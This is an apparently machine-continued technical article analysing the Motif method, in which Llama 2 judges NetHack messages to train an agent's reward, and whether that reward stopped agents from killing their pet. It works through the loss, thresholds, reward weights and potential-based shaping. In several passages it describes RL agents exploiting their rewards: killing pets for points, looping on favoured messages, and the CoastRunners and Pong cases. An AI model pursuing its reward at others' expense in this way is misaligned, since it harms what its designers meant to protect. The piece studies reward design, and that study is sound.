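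The researchers drew 500,000 pairs from these screens. At least 80% of NetHack screens show no message, so a random draw would leave both messages blank in at least about 64% of pairs. Only 5% to 10% of the pairs had identical messages, which suggests the selection favoured screens with text. The researchers marked the identical pairs as "none" without querying the language model.

For the other pairs, they used the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, a language model that Meta released in 2023. They prompted it to act as a "helpful and honest judge" of good play and progress in NetHack. They instructed it to describe the game and its goal, analyse and compare the two messages, and then choose the message more likely to mean progress towards the goal or answer "None".

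The default prompt also includes a hint telling Llama 2 to prefer agents that maximise the game's score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs. The prompt contains no mention of pets and no request for a moral judgement. If Llama 2 judges against harming a pet, this comes from its earlier training, despite the hint to favour the score.

Agents trained only on the intrinsic reward still scored well when the researchers left the hint out, though not as well as with it. Other hints also had the intended effects. Compared with agents whose prompt had no hint, those with a hint to favour gold collected 106% more of it, those hinted towards combat killed 150% more monsters, and those hinted towards descending did so 17% more often.

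A program searches Llama 2's answer for the verdict. If it finds none, it prompts the model once more, and if the second answer has no verdict either, it discards the pair. Llama 2 gave a usable answer about 90% of the time.

The paper prints two of the answers in full. In one, Llama 2 compared "There is a staircase up here. You see here an orcish helm." with "It's solid stone." It chose the first message, explaining that the staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon and that the helmet could help in a fight. Klissarov and colleagues present this as an example of anticipation. But in NetHack the message refers to a staircase leading up, so the first part of the explanation is wrong. The choice is still defensible because only the first message mentions a useful item.

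In the other answer, Llama 2 compared "It's solid stone." with a blank message and declined to choose.

The language model that judges the captions needs knowledge of the game. When asked what NetHack is, Llama 2 described the dungeon, the Amulet and permanent death, while an older model, FLAN-T5 XXL, called it a first-person shooter. Model size also mattered. Agents succeeded more often at reaching the third dungeon level when the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 judged the captions than when the 13-billion or 7-billion version did.

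### From choices to numbers

Llama 2 would take far too long to judge every step while the agent plays. Klissarov and colleagues estimate that one graphics processor takes about 72 hours to label 100,000 pairs, so 500,000 pairs take about 360 hours. Their standard training run lasts 2 billion steps, and judging each step at the same speed would take about 1.4 million hours. The much smaller reward model only has to learn from the 500,000 judgements once, and can then rate any message almost instantly.

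The reward model reads a message as a string of characters and returns one number, r. For a pair of observations, the numbers determine how likely the judge is to prefer the first:

$$P_\phi[o_1 \succ o_2] = \frac{e^{r_\phi(o_1)}}{e^{r_\phi(o_1)} + e^{r_\phi(o_2)}}$$

Here o₁ and o₂ are the two observations, ≻ means "preferred to", and φ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. Christiano and colleagues used the same formula, except that they added up the rewards over each clip. They compared it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win.

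Suppose the reward model gives "You descend the stairs." a score of 3, "You kill the newt!" a 2 and "Thump!" a −1 (all invented values). The stairs message scores 1 higher than the newt message, so the predicted probability that Llama 2 prefers it is e³ / (e³ + e²), or about 73%. The newt message scores 3 higher than "Thump!", so the predicted probability that Llama 2 prefers it is about 95%. For two messages with equal scores, the probability would be 50%.

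Training adjusts φ so that these probabilities fit Llama 2's recorded choices. It does this by making the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all pairs, as small as possible. For a single pair, the loss is:

$$\ell(y, p) = \begin{cases} -\log p & \text{if } y = 1 \\ -\log(1-p) & \text{if } y = 2 \\ -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\log p + \log(1-p)\big) & \text{if } y = \varnothing \end{cases}$$

Here y is Llama 2's verdict, which is 1, 2 or ∅ (for "none"). The predicted probability that Llama 2 prefers the first message is p, and the predicted probability that it prefers the second is 1 − p.

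If the stairs are the first message and the newt is the second, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, when Llama 2 chooses the stairs, and −log 0.27, or about 1.31, when it chooses the newt. Training to reduce the higher loss moves the two numbers closer together and, if Llama 2 keeps choosing the newt, eventually reverses their order.

If Llama 2 answered "none", the loss is the average of those two values, or about 0.81. This loss is smallest, at 0.69, when both probabilities are 50%, so training on a "none" moves the two numbers closer together. Christiano and colleagues treated ties the same way but discarded pairs that people couldn't compare. Motif uses "none" for both cases, so the reward model learns to score two messages about equally even when Llama 2 couldn't compare them.

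Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, to allow for mistakes. Motif's loss makes no such allowance, although the language model can misread a message, as the staircase example shows.

### What the numbers reward

Klissarov and colleagues used the reward model's output to rank messages that they had kept out of training. The messages near the top included "The door opens.", "With great effort you move the boulder.", "You descend the stairs." and several reports of kills. Those near the bottom included "Unknown command 'M'.", "You collapse under your load." and "Really attack Sneem?", which appears when the hero is about to attack a character who isn't hostile.

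Many of the top messages describe events, such as a door opening, that don't raise the score themselves but often come before something that does. An agent that learns only from the score has to open many doors, and find something valuable behind some of them, before it can connect opening doors with a higher score. Motif's agent gets its reward as soon as the door opens, which makes it easier to learn which action was worth repeating.

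The ranking also contains obvious noise. "It's a wall." and "The black naga hatchling bites!" are among the top messages, although neither describes anything good for the hero. Klissarov and colleagues noticed that Llama 2 tends to prefer longer messages, which may also distort the reward.

Klissarov and colleagues removed comparison pairs from the highest-scoring games, or from both the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring, and trained new agents on the reward learned from the rest. Performance fell only slightly with about 100,000 pairs left, even when no remaining game had scored above 700, but it collapsed once only a few tens of thousands remained. The cuts reduced both the number of pairs and the range of play they covered, so the experiment can't show which reduction lowered performance.

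### Adjusting the numbers before training

The loss depends only on differences between rewards. Adding 5 to every message's reward would leave all the probabilities unchanged, but it could greatly change how an agent behaves, because the agent would then earn more from a longer game, whatever happened in it. The spread of the rewards is also a problem, because if the judge is perfectly consistent, the loss keeps falling as the rewards move further apart.

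Ibarz and colleagues write that reinforcement learning with neural networks is very sensitive to the scale of the reward, and they readjusted the scale of their reward every 100,000 steps. Jelley and colleagues call this kind of adjustment crucial but often overlooked.

In Motif, the adjustment has three steps. The first is normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the rewards and divides the result by their standard deviation (a measure of spread). After that, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The other two steps are in this formula:

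$$r_{\text{int}}(m) = \mathbb{1}[r_\phi(m) \geq \epsilon]\cdot\frac{r_\phi(m)}{N(m)^\beta}$$

Here m is the message and ε is a threshold, set at the median of the rewards. Any message below the median earns 0. N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode, including this time, and β is 3, so the reward for a message falls to 1/8 of its original size on the second appearance and to 1/27 on the third.

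To continue the example, suppose that the mean and the median are both 1 and the standard deviation is 2:

| Message | Reward model's number | After normalisation | First appearance | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You descend the stairs." | 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.125 | 0.037 |
| "You kill the newt!" | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.019 |
| "Thump!" | −1 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The purpose of the threshold is to remove noise, because an imperfect judge makes mistakes. But the reward also loses information. "Thump!" started well below the average and ends up at 0, so the agent is no longer punished for causing it. The same happens to every other message in the lower half, including those about kicking a kitten. An agent can still learn to avoid such events if they cost it a chance to earn something better, but the intrinsic reward has almost no direct penalties left. (A message could keep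 a small negative value only if the median were below the mean.)

Dividing by the cube of the count means that repeating a message earns very little. The sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … never exceeds about 1.2, so all the later appearances of a message in one episode add at most about 20% to the reward from the first. In the game's score, by contrast, killing a thirteenth newt adds as much as killing the first.

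This also prevents endless circling like the boat's in CoastRunners, at least when the loop keeps producing the same text. However, slightly different messages, such as "$ - 3 gold pieces." and "$ - 4 gold pieces.", have separate counts, although for the player they are almost the same event. The agent also earns only an eighth as much for the second staircase as for the first, although going deeper is just as important the second time.

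Klissarov and colleagues tested these choices on the score task. The threshold and the exponent could vary widely with little effect on performance, but the method failed without division by the count. Llama 2 favours messages about weapons and armour, which is a reasonable preference for NetHack, but the agents in this task had no commands for using these objects and got stuck in loops seeking them out.

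Motif's success depends on Llama 2's preferences as well as on the count. In another test, the researchers gave every message the same value of 1 and kept the rest of the method. This rewarded agents for variety without any input from Llama 2, and they did not come close to Motif's results.

### Training the agent

In the last phase, the agent plays NetHack and learns from a weighted sum of the two rewards, with weight α₁ on the intrinsic reward and α₂ on the game's own. Klissarov and colleagues set α₁ to 0.1. When they included the game's reward, they set α₂ to 0.1 for the score task and to 10 for the tasks that give a reward only for reaching a goal. Equal weights don't necessarily give the two rewards equal influence, because a point of score and a unit of the adjusted reward are different quantities. The agents with the 33.4% pet-kill rate trained with α₂ = 0, so their reward didn't include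 the score.

The learning algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that limits how far each update can change the policy. Training runs 480 copies of the game at once. At the reported speed of about 20,000 frames a second, 2 billion steps take a little over a day.

Llama 2 isn't used in this phase, and the reward model no longer changes. Klissarov and colleagues chose this setup for simplicity, but as an agent improves, it reaches situations that the early comparisons didn't cover, and the reward model can be badly wrong about them. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some of their Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same rally continued indefinitely.

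Motif's recordings cover ten stages of training, which should reduce this risk. But its agents sometimes scored twice as much as the agents in the recordings, so they probably met messages that Llama 2 had never judged. The reward model can score those only by their similarity to messages it was trained on. Later versions of the method learn the reward differently. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) learns it while the agent plays, and *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov et al., 2025) learns a separate reward for each skill.

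### A reward based only on the message

The reward model receives only the current message, while the agent also receives the area of the map around the hero and figures such as health and hunger. The reward model therefore gives "You descend the stairs." the same number whether the hero is strong and well fed or close to death, even though going deeper may be a good move in the first case and fatal in the second. Llama 2's answer about the blank message also mentions this problem, adding that the hero's surroundings, inventory and dungeon level matter for judging progress.

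Some messages are also ambiguous. NetHack calls a monster that the hero can't see "it", so "You hit it." could describe an attack on an enemy or on a companion. Other messages combine unrelated events. For example, "This orange is delicious! You feel weak now." reports both a meal and dangerous hunger, and the reward model has to score both with a single number. The reward model also can't judge an event that produces no message.

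The reward model has no memory of earlier events either. The count records how often a message has appeared, but not what led to it. A hero who fights a former ally in self-defence gets the same caption as one who attacks without cause.

The reward model does not receive the agent's action or any information about why the agent chose it. The model gives the question "Really attack Sneem?" a low reward as soon as it appears, before the agent has answered. An agent that presses n and spares Sneem therefore receives the same reward for that screen as one that presses y. Any difference in reward has to come from the messages that follow.

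## Did the learned reward stop the agent from killing its pet?

The learned reward made the killing much rarer but did not stop it. Klissarov and colleagues report a pet-kill rate of 99.4% ± 0.63% for the agent trained on the game score and 33.4% ± 25.14% for the agent trained with Motif's reward. Their wording seems to mean that the second agent was trained on Motif's reward alone. That agent also finished with a higher score than the first.

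Shorter games can't explain the lower rate, because Motif's agent lived longer and so had more time to kill its pet. The other two thirds of the pets didn't necessarily survive, since monsters may have killed some and the agent may have left others behind on an earlier level. The paper gives no survival rate for pets.

### How much the agents differed

Klissarov and colleagues don't say what the ± means or how many training runs it is based on. For other experiments, they give either the standard deviation over ten runs or a 95% confidence interval over five.

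The ± figures are too small to be standard deviations over individual games. In each game, the agent either kills its pet or doesn't, so the standard deviation would be about 47 percentage points for a rate of 33.4% and about 8 for a rate of 99.4%. The ± figures most likely describe differences between separately trained agents.

If the reported spread is the standard deviation over ten agents, at most one of them could have killed its pet as often as the score-trained agents did, because two would push the standard deviation well above 25 points. For example, pet-kill rates of 5, 10, 12, 20, 25, 30, 38, 50, 60 and 84% (invented values) would give the reported average and almost exactly the reported spread, though the true rates may be quite different.

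Under this reading, a 95% confidence interval for the average rate runs from about 15% to 51%. If the ± is already a confidence interval over five agents, the range is about 8% to 59%. Both ranges are far below 99.4%, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to a few lucky training runs.

But the learned reward didn't produce consistent treatment of the pet. Separate training runs normally differ only by chance, such as in the network's random starting values and the dungeons the agent meets. Practically every agent trained on the score developed the same habit. With Motif's reward, some agents must have killed their pets much more often than others, so a developer who trained only one agent could not have known in advance how it would treat its pet.

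The result also shows that an agent can reach the scores in these experiments without killing its pet, but not that sparing the pet raises the score. Klissarov and colleagues don't compare games in which the same agent killed its pet with games in which it didn't. Motif's agents also killed more monsters and gained more experience levels, which could easily make up for the 16 points they missed by sparing a kitten.

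### An agent with no points to gain

Motif's agent receives a reward based on Llama 2's judgements, but it also stops receiving the score, which was the reason to kill the pet. Either change could explain the fall from 99.4% to 33.4%.

Removing the score is the simplest explanation. Killing a kitten takes a specific command and a confirmation, and an agent has little reason to learn that sequence if it earns no reward. The large spread also fits this explanation. If an act has no noticeable effect on the reward, training doesn't push the agent firmly towards or away from it, and its frequency depends on whatever else the agent has learned.

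However, killing the pet in a third of games is a lot when the agent gains nothing by it. Some of these deaths may be a side effect of kicking doors. Motif's reward model rates "As you kick the door, it crashes open!" among the highest of all messages, which gives the agent an incentive to kick doors, and a pet that stays close will sometimes be in the way. But the agent would still have to answer "yes" to the confirmation question, so stray kicks probably don't account for many deaths.

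Another possibility is that Motif rewarded the agent for some of the killing. The reward model gives high values to "You kill the newt!", "You kill the gecko!" and several similar messages. It processes each message as a string of characters, and "You kill the poor kitten!" begins with the same words. Unless training on Llama 2's comparisons led it to treat this message differently, it may have given the message a value above the median, and the agent would then have received a reward for killing the kitten.

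Llama 2 probably judged some messages of this kind. The recordings contain about 10,000 games and 10 million screens, so if the agent killed its starting pet in nearly every game, about one screen in 1,000 would report it. The 500,000 pairs contain a million screens, so roughly 1,000 of them could show a pet's death. This estimate is probably high, because the recordings include games from early in training, when the agents may not yet have learned to kill their pets. On the other hand, the pairs seem to contain more screens with text than a random draw would. Klissarov and colleagues print no rankings that include such a message, so we can't tell from them whether its value was above or below the median.

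### Better rewards elsewhere

Motif's agent may also have spared its pet because attacking it would have delayed other rewards. The agent earns rewards for opening doors, finding hidden passages and descending stairs.

The delay is too short to matter much. If the killing takes five steps and the discount factor is 0.999, the delay reduces the value of all later rewards by about 0.5%. An agent can kill the kitten and still open all the same doors. The score-trained agents killed their pets even though they could earn three times as many points by reaching a new dungeon level as by killing a kitten.

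A living pet may be more useful to Motif's agent than to the score-trained agent, though. Klissarov and colleagues write that Motif's reward encourages survival, and an agent that lives longer can benefit more from a companion that fights monsters. How much the pet helped these agents survive is unknown.

The pet also competes less with Motif's agent for rewards. When a pet kills three newts, the score-trained agent misses the full points for all three. Motif divides the reward for a repeated message by the cube of its count. If the agent has already killed one newt itself, killing three more would earn it only 1/8 + 1/27 + 1/64, or about 18%, of the reward for the first, so it loses little when the pet kills them instead. This removes most of the second incentive that Klissarov and colleagues give for killing the pet. Dividing any reward by the same count would have this effect, regardless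 of Llama 2's preferences about pets.

### Did Llama 2's judgement protect the pet?

Klissarov and colleagues instead favour the explanation that the learned reward captures a human intuition against killing the pet. Their evidence is the lower pet-kill rate, which the other explanations could also account for. The ranking of messages might provide separate support, since messages about kicking a kitten and a little dog are near the bottom.

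If the reward model also gave a low value to the pet's death, the agent would have earned nothing for killing a kitten, unlike for killing a newt. The lack of a reward could have protected the pet, but the agent would have faced no penalty for harming it. Motif's threshold turns values below the median into zero, so harming the pet would count the same as entering an unknown command.

The messages themselves are weak evidence of concern for the animal:

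| Message | Prompt | Position |
|---|---|---|
| "You kick the kitten. The kitten jumps, nimbly evading your kick." | Default | Among the lowest |
| "The little dog jumps, nimbly evading your kick." | Default | Among the lowest |
| "You swap places with your kitten." | Default | Among the lowest |
| "You swap places with your kitten." | Go down the dungeon | Among those that rose most |
| "Really attack the little dog? [yn] (n)" | Engage in combat | Among those that rose most |
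| "You kill the poor kitten!" | Any | Not in the printed lists |

Both kicks in the table miss. A judge that rated events only by whether they helped win the game would rate a failed attack low whatever its target, and "You miss it." is also among the lowest-rated messages. The list includes "It yowls.", which could be a cry of pain, but the message doesn't identify the animal or what happened to it. No message in the printed lists clearly describes a successful blow against a pet. A fairer test would compare a kick that hits a kitten with one that hits a newt.

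Swapping places with the kitten is harmless, so a preference for protecting the pet wouldn't explain why that message ranks near the kicks. Perhaps Llama 2 ranked the swap low because it showed no progress, or perhaps the reward model learned that messages containing the word "kitten" tend to lose comparisons. A low rank for a message about a pet is therefore not enough to show that Llama 2 penalized harming it.

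When the prompt favoured going down the dungeon, the same message was among those that rose most. Klissarov and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 took the swap as a sign that the agent was moving quickly. The kitten was no better or worse off under this prompt, so the change must have come from what the message seemed to imply about reaching the goal.

The question about attacking Sneem, who isn't hostile, is slightly better evidence, because it ranks among the lowest messages even though the default prompt recommends killing monsters. Llama 2 may have treated some targets as wrong to attack. But attacking a peaceful character is also a bad move in NetHack, so Llama 2 could have ranked the question low by judging only whether a message helps the player win.

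### What happened when the prompt asked for combat

In the combat prompt, Klissarov and colleagues told Llama 2 to prefer agents that fight, for instance by killing monsters, and never to prefer agents that collect gold or go down the dungeon. They gave no instruction about pets. They compared each message's rank under this prompt with its rank under a prompt without a hint. The question about attacking the little dog was one of the ten messages they list as rising most, alongside "You hit the newt." and "The jackal bites!"

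According to the paper, the reward "starts to encourage attacking the pet" because the prompt makes combat the goal regardless of the target. A person firmly opposed to hurting the dog would normally take "engage in combat" to mean fighting enemies.

The rise in rank doesn't prove that the agent received any reward for attacking its pet, because the paper gives neither the old rank nor the new one. If the question about the dog rose from 950th to 600th among 1,000 messages, it would still be below the median, so the threshold would set its value to zero. If it rose to 400th, the agent would receive a reward as soon as the question appeared.

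Klissarov and colleagues don't report how often agents trained with the combat prompt killed their pets. If the rate stayed near a third, the changed ranking would seem to have had little effect on how agents treated their pets. A rate near 100% would show that one sentence in the prompt can undo whatever protection the default reward provided.

### Agents whose pets nobody counted

Klissarov and colleagues trained several other agents that could help tell the explanations apart. They report how well these agents performed but not how often the agents killed their pets.

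| Agent | What its pet-kill rate would show |
|---|---|
| Trained on the score and Motif's reward together | Whether the learned reward protects the pet when killing it still earns points |
| Trained only on a curiosity reward | How often an agent kills its pet without the score or a language model |
| Trained with every message worth 1 | How much of the fall comes from counting messages instead of judging them |
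| Trained on Motif's reward with a lower threshold or none | Whether a direct penalty for harm protects the pet better |

The agent with the combined reward matters most in practice, because it earned the highest scores and a developer who wants good performance would probably choose it. Its reward also restores the incentive to kill the pet while keeping Llama 2's judgements, so examining this agent would test the effect of those judgements much more directly than the published comparison does.

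A method such as Random Network Distillation would suit the curiosity reward. The screen that reports a pet's death might be unfamiliar at first, but the reward for seeing it would shrink as it reappeared in later games. After enough training, the agent would have little reason either to kill the pet or to spare it. If it still killed its pet in about a third of games, removing the score would be enough to explain Motif's result. If it did so much more often, something in Motif's reward must have reduced the killing.

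The agent that earns 1 for every message uses the same count as Motif, so it too would lose little reward when a pet kills newts. But it would also be rewarded for "You kill the poor kitten!", since every new message has the same value. A high pet-kill rate would therefore show only that an agent kills its pet when it is rewarded for doing so, not that Llama 2 had made Motif's agent kinder.

Removing the threshold would let negative values reach the agent. Suppose a kick at the kitten has a value of −1.5 after normalisation. The first such message in a game would subtract 1.5 from the agent's reward, but the count would shrink the penalty to about 0.19 for the second and 0.06 for the third. The same rule that stops an agent from collecting a reward endlessly would leave repeated cruelty almost unpunished. The agent would still receive the full penalty for killing a single pet, because the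 message about its death would normally be appearing for the first time.

Klissarov and colleagues varied the threshold and found little effect on the score. This doesn't settle the question about the pet, because an agent could treat its pet very differently and still score about the same. An agent that spares a kitten gives up only 16 points, which would hardly show in a graph of average scores.

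### What the released data can answer

Klissarov and colleagues released a file of raw results in their code repository. According to its description, the file lists the average return at each stage of training, for each task and for several separate runs. The description doesn't mention pet deaths, so the file seems unlikely to show how the 33.4% varied from agent to agent.

The repository also includes the captions and Llama 2's choices between them. Anyone could search these for messages about a pet's death and count how often Llama 2 preferred the alternative. This would require no new training and would address the largest gap in the argument about protective judgement. If Llama 2 usually preferred "You kill the poor kitten!" to a message about an ordinary event, the explanation would be much less plausible.

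The choices cover the same pairs under several prompts, including the default prompt, one without a hint and one with a request for combat. A researcher could therefore count how many choices change with the prompt among the pairs that involve harm to a pet. The researcher could then train the reward model on each set of choices and check whether the message about the pet's death has a value above the median.

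Measuring the missing pet-kill rates would take more work because it requires training new agents. Most of the comparisons need only a changed number, since the released program has separate settings for the weight of each reward, the threshold and the exponent of the count. A run takes a little over a day on the hardware used in the paper, and ten runs of each version would be enough to see whether the large spread returns. The repository also has a tool that replays a trained agent and lists the top messages in each game, which could show whether an agent that kills its pet is rewarded for it.

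### Later systems did not report pet deaths

*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Reinforcement Learning Journal, 2025) introduced a system called ONI. Motif collects its captions and completes its reward before the agent trains. In ONI, the agent sends captions to a language model while it plays, and the reward changes as the answers come back. The language model is much slower than the game, so the agent doesn't wait for the answers. Over 2 billion steps, the language model labels about 810,000 captions, or roughly 0.04% of what the agent observes.

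ONI has three versions. The simplest stores each caption with a label of 1 for helpful or 0 for unhelpful, and gives the agent that number when the caption appears again. The second trains a small network on the labels so it can also rate new captions. The third compares pairs of captions, as Motif does.

Learning the reward during play, as ONI does, may be better for the pet. Motif needs recordings from score-trained agents, which have learned to kill their pets. ONI starts without recordings, so its language model receives captions about a pet's death only if the agent causes or witnesses one. If the agent starts killing pets, the language model can judge those events while the agent is still training.

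The two versions that use labels cannot mark an event as bad. Their prompt groups "unhelpful, neutral, and lukewarm" messages together, and they all earn 0, so at worst killing a kitten counts the same as finding a closed door. The prompt also defines helpfulness by progress in the game and recommends killing monsters. In the simplest version, the language model labels each caption only once. If it labeled "You kill the poor kitten!" as helpful, the agent could collect a reward for that caption for the rest of its training.

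*Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* doesn't report pet deaths. It reports the agents' scores, success at reaching certain places, experience and dungeon levels, gold collected and number of locations explored. On these measures, the version with a trained network matched Motif on all tasks except the search for the Oracle, where it still did well.

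One of its comparisons is still relevant to the pet. The researchers built a reward that doesn't use a language model as judge, but measures how closely the words of a caption match those of a written goal. Agents trained on this reward performed about as well as those trained with ONI or Motif on several tasks. Yet the reward hardly differed between "collect gold but do not kill monsters" and the opposite instruction, and the two goals produced nearly identical agents. Good performance in the early part of NetHack is therefore not evidence that a reward contains a judgement about whom the agent may harm.

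MaestroMotif extends Motif by using a separate reward for each of five skills, such as exploring a level or trading with shopkeepers. A person describes the skills, and a language model's comparisons provide the rewards. A second language model writes the program that decides which skill the agent should use. The agent never receives the game's score, so it has no direct incentive to kill its pet for points.

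Klissarov et al. tested whether the agent could reach particular places, deal with shopkeepers and altars, and complete longer sequences of goals. They didn't report pet deaths either, but they say that agents have now solved the staircase task and the closely related pet task from the original environment. Current agents can therefore reach the stairs with a living pet when they are rewarded for it.

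Two changes in MaestroMotif could affect the pet in opposite ways. The count of repeated messages covers only the last 20 steps instead of the whole game. If a skill rewards kills, the agent can earn the full reward for another newt after a short wait, so a pet that kills newts again competes with the agent for reward. The judge also receives more information than in Motif, including the hero's dungeon and experience levels and how the situation has changed over the past 100 steps. This could help it distinguish an attack on a companion from an ordinary fight.

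The prompt for the comparisons also contains a rule that might protect the pet by accident. Under this rule, the language model must refuse "above everything else" to anger the hero's god, for example by causing thunder. In NetHack, killing a pet causes a rumble of distant thunder, so a model that connected the two would have to rate the killing low under every skill. But MaestroMotif sets a higher reward threshold than Motif does, and only the top 15% of values produce any reward, or the top 5% for the skill of exploring. The agent would therefore receive no reward for killing the pet, but no penalty either.

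## How strong must the learned signal be to outweigh the score?

When a developer adds the learned reward to the score, the learned reward has to outweigh the points for killing the pet. An agent that maximises the weighted sum of the two rewards will spare its pet only if

$$\alpha_1\,(I_{\text{spare}} - I_{\text{kill}}) > \alpha_2\,(S_{\text{kill}} - S_{\text{spare}})$$

I is the discounted intrinsic reward and S the discounted score that the agent can expect from this moment on. The left side is the intrinsic reward the agent loses by killing the pet, and the right side is the score it gains, each multiplied by its weight. Only the ratio of the two weights matters.

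The right side includes more than the 16 points for killing a kitten. Suppose the pet would have taken another 8 points' worth of newts from the agent, but would also have helped it survive to earn 4 more points (both values are invented). Killing the pet then gains the agent 16 + 8 − 4 = 20 points. If the pet's help were worth more than 24 points, the right side would be negative, and a well-trained agent would spare its pet even with the score as its only reward.

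For the left side, suppose that the message about the pet's death has a value of −1.5 after normalisation and that the developer has removed Motif's threshold, so the agent receives the full penalty. With α₁ at 0.1, as in Motif, the penalty counts as 0.15. The agent's choice then depends on the weight of the score:

| Weight on the score (α₂) | Weighted gain from killing | Choice with a penalty of 1.5 | Choice with no penalty |
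|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Spare | No preference |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | Spare | Kill |
| 0.0075 | 0.15 | No preference | Kill |
| 0.1 | 2 | Kill | Kill |

The last row has the weights that Klissarov and colleagues used for the score task. At those weights, the penalty would have to be greater than 20 to protect the pet. The normalised rewards have a standard deviation of 1, so the message about the pet's death would have to lie more than 20 standard deviations below the average. A reward model is unlikely to produce such a value, however negative the language model's judgements of that message are.

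In the tasks with a distant goal, killing the pet earns nothing by itself. Reaching the goal is worth 50 in Motif's version of these tasks, and α₂ is 10, so success counts as 500. Ignoring discounting, if killing the pet raised the chance of success by just 0.03 percentage points, the gain would cancel a weighted penalty of 0.15. If the pet's help raised the chance of success by the same amount, the agent would have an equally strong reason to keep it.

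### When the penalty is zero

Motif's threshold sets the reward for a message below the median to 0, so the agent receives no penalty. The left side of the inequality can then be positive only if killing the pet makes the agent miss out on other intrinsic rewards.

The killing delays all later rewards, which lowers their value by only about 0.5%. For that loss to outweigh 20 points, the later rewards would have to be worth about 4,000 points, more than five times the average score of Küttler and colleagues' monks.

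The pet could matter more by helping the agent survive, because a longer life brings more messages. But Motif gives so little reward for repeats that a message with a value of 1 can never add more than about 1.2 in one episode. At equal weights, a living pet would have to lead the agent to between 17 and 20 such messages that it would otherwise have missed, and more if they came late in the game. A strong pet might do that for a weak hero, but a kitten that can die fighting a newt probably wouldn't.

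So better-paid alternatives protect the pet only if the agent has to choose between them and the killing.

### Motif's test of the weights

Klissarov and colleagues trained agents on the score task with several values of α₂, the weight on the score, while keeping the intrinsic weight fixed. The agents scored best when α₂ was about 0.1, the same as the intrinsic weight. With larger values, performance tended to fall because the agent lost the guidance that had taught it to fight and explore. It eventually fell to the level of the agent trained on the score alone.

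The test measured the score and didn't count pet deaths. With a very large α₂, the agent has nearly the same reward as the score-trained agent, so it would presumably kill its pet nearly as often. But the weight at which killing starts to increase the agent's total reward could be far below the weight at which the score begins to fall. In the example with a penalty of 1.5, killing increases the total reward once α₂ exceeds 0.0075, while the best-scoring weight is about thirteen times higher. In that case, a developer who chose the weight by score alone would pick one too high for the penalty to deter killing.

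### Signals that leave the best policy unchanged

Raising the weight on a learned reward has a risk of its own, because the agent may start to pursue that reward at the expense of the task. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of added reward that avoids this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and for each step from a state s to the next state s′ adds

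$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

To see why this is safe, add up the discounted extra rewards over T steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every state between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The term with γ^T shrinks to zero as the game goes on, provided that the potentials are bounded. If the game ends, the designer makes this term zero by setting the potential of every final state to zero. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and it depends only on where the agent started. Every policy's return therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best.

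Suppose a designer tries to protect the pet this way by setting the potential to 10 while it is alive and 0 once it is dead. With a discount factor of 0.999, an agent that kills its pet on the first step loses 10 at once. An agent that spares it loses 0.01 on every step (0.999 × 10 − 10), and another 10 if the game ends with the pet alive. The discounted total of those losses is also exactly 10. Raising the potential to 1,000 would raise both losses equally, so if killing the pet was the best policy under the score alone, it would still be the best policy.

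Such a signal can still change how fast an agent learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with this extra reward makes the same updates as a learner without it whose initial estimates of each action's value are different. The potential therefore works like a hint given before training. A hint that living pets are valuable could save a lot of training in the pet task, where the best policy brings the animal to the stairs. In the score task, it could only delay the agent's discovery that killing them raises the score. Bahrpeyma (2026) warns in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the equivalence covers simple learners that keep a table of values and doesn't automatically extend to neural networks.

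Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any added reward that is not a difference of potentials may change which policy is best. A reward meant to save the pet has to change the best policy, even though this is usually something to avoid. Motif's reward can change it because the agent receives the value of each message directly, not as such a difference.

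Recent research has mostly tried to stop intrinsic rewards from changing which policy is best. *Reward-Zero* (2026) notes that many of these rewards change during training or depend on what a network has learned, which can break the assumptions behind the guarantee and bias the policy. Bahrpeyma explains that a potential can change during training without breaking the guarantee if each step subtracts the old potential of the state the agent leaves and adds the new potential of the state it enters. A system that revises its reward during play, like ONI, could in principle use this form. The guarantee doesn't apply to an agent trained only on the learned reward, because there is no task reward whose best policy it could preserve.

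*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of making an intrinsic reward safe in Montezuma's Revenge, with Random Network Distillation as the reward. One earlier method lets the agent collect intrinsic rewards throughout an episode and subtracts them all on the last step. Because of discounting, cancelling a reward from the start of a 1,000-step episode requires a final deduction about 23,000 times the original reward when the discount factor is 0.99. Agents trained this way never scored a point. Another method fades the intrinsic reward to zero by the middle of training. Its agents started well but got much worse as that point approached and never recovered.

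Their own method compares separate estimates of the game reward and the intrinsic reward. It corrects the intrinsic reward only when that reward would make an action that looks better than the agent's usual play on the game reward alone look worse, or the reverse. All versions did better than the earlier safe methods, and one that phased in the correction also beat the uncorrected intrinsic reward.

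This is an advance for developers who trust the game's reward, but it would not protect the pet. If killing the kitten raises the expected score, the method would treat any penalty large enough to prevent the killing as an error and cancel it. The method that fades out the intrinsic reward would protect the pet only temporarily, because the agent would train on the score alone for the second half of its training.

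### A penalty written by hand

If the designer already knows that the agent should not kill its pet, the most direct solution is to subtract a fixed amount c from the reward whenever the agent kills it. A short program can recognise the message about the pet's death, so no language model is needed. The designer only has to make c larger than the gain in score.

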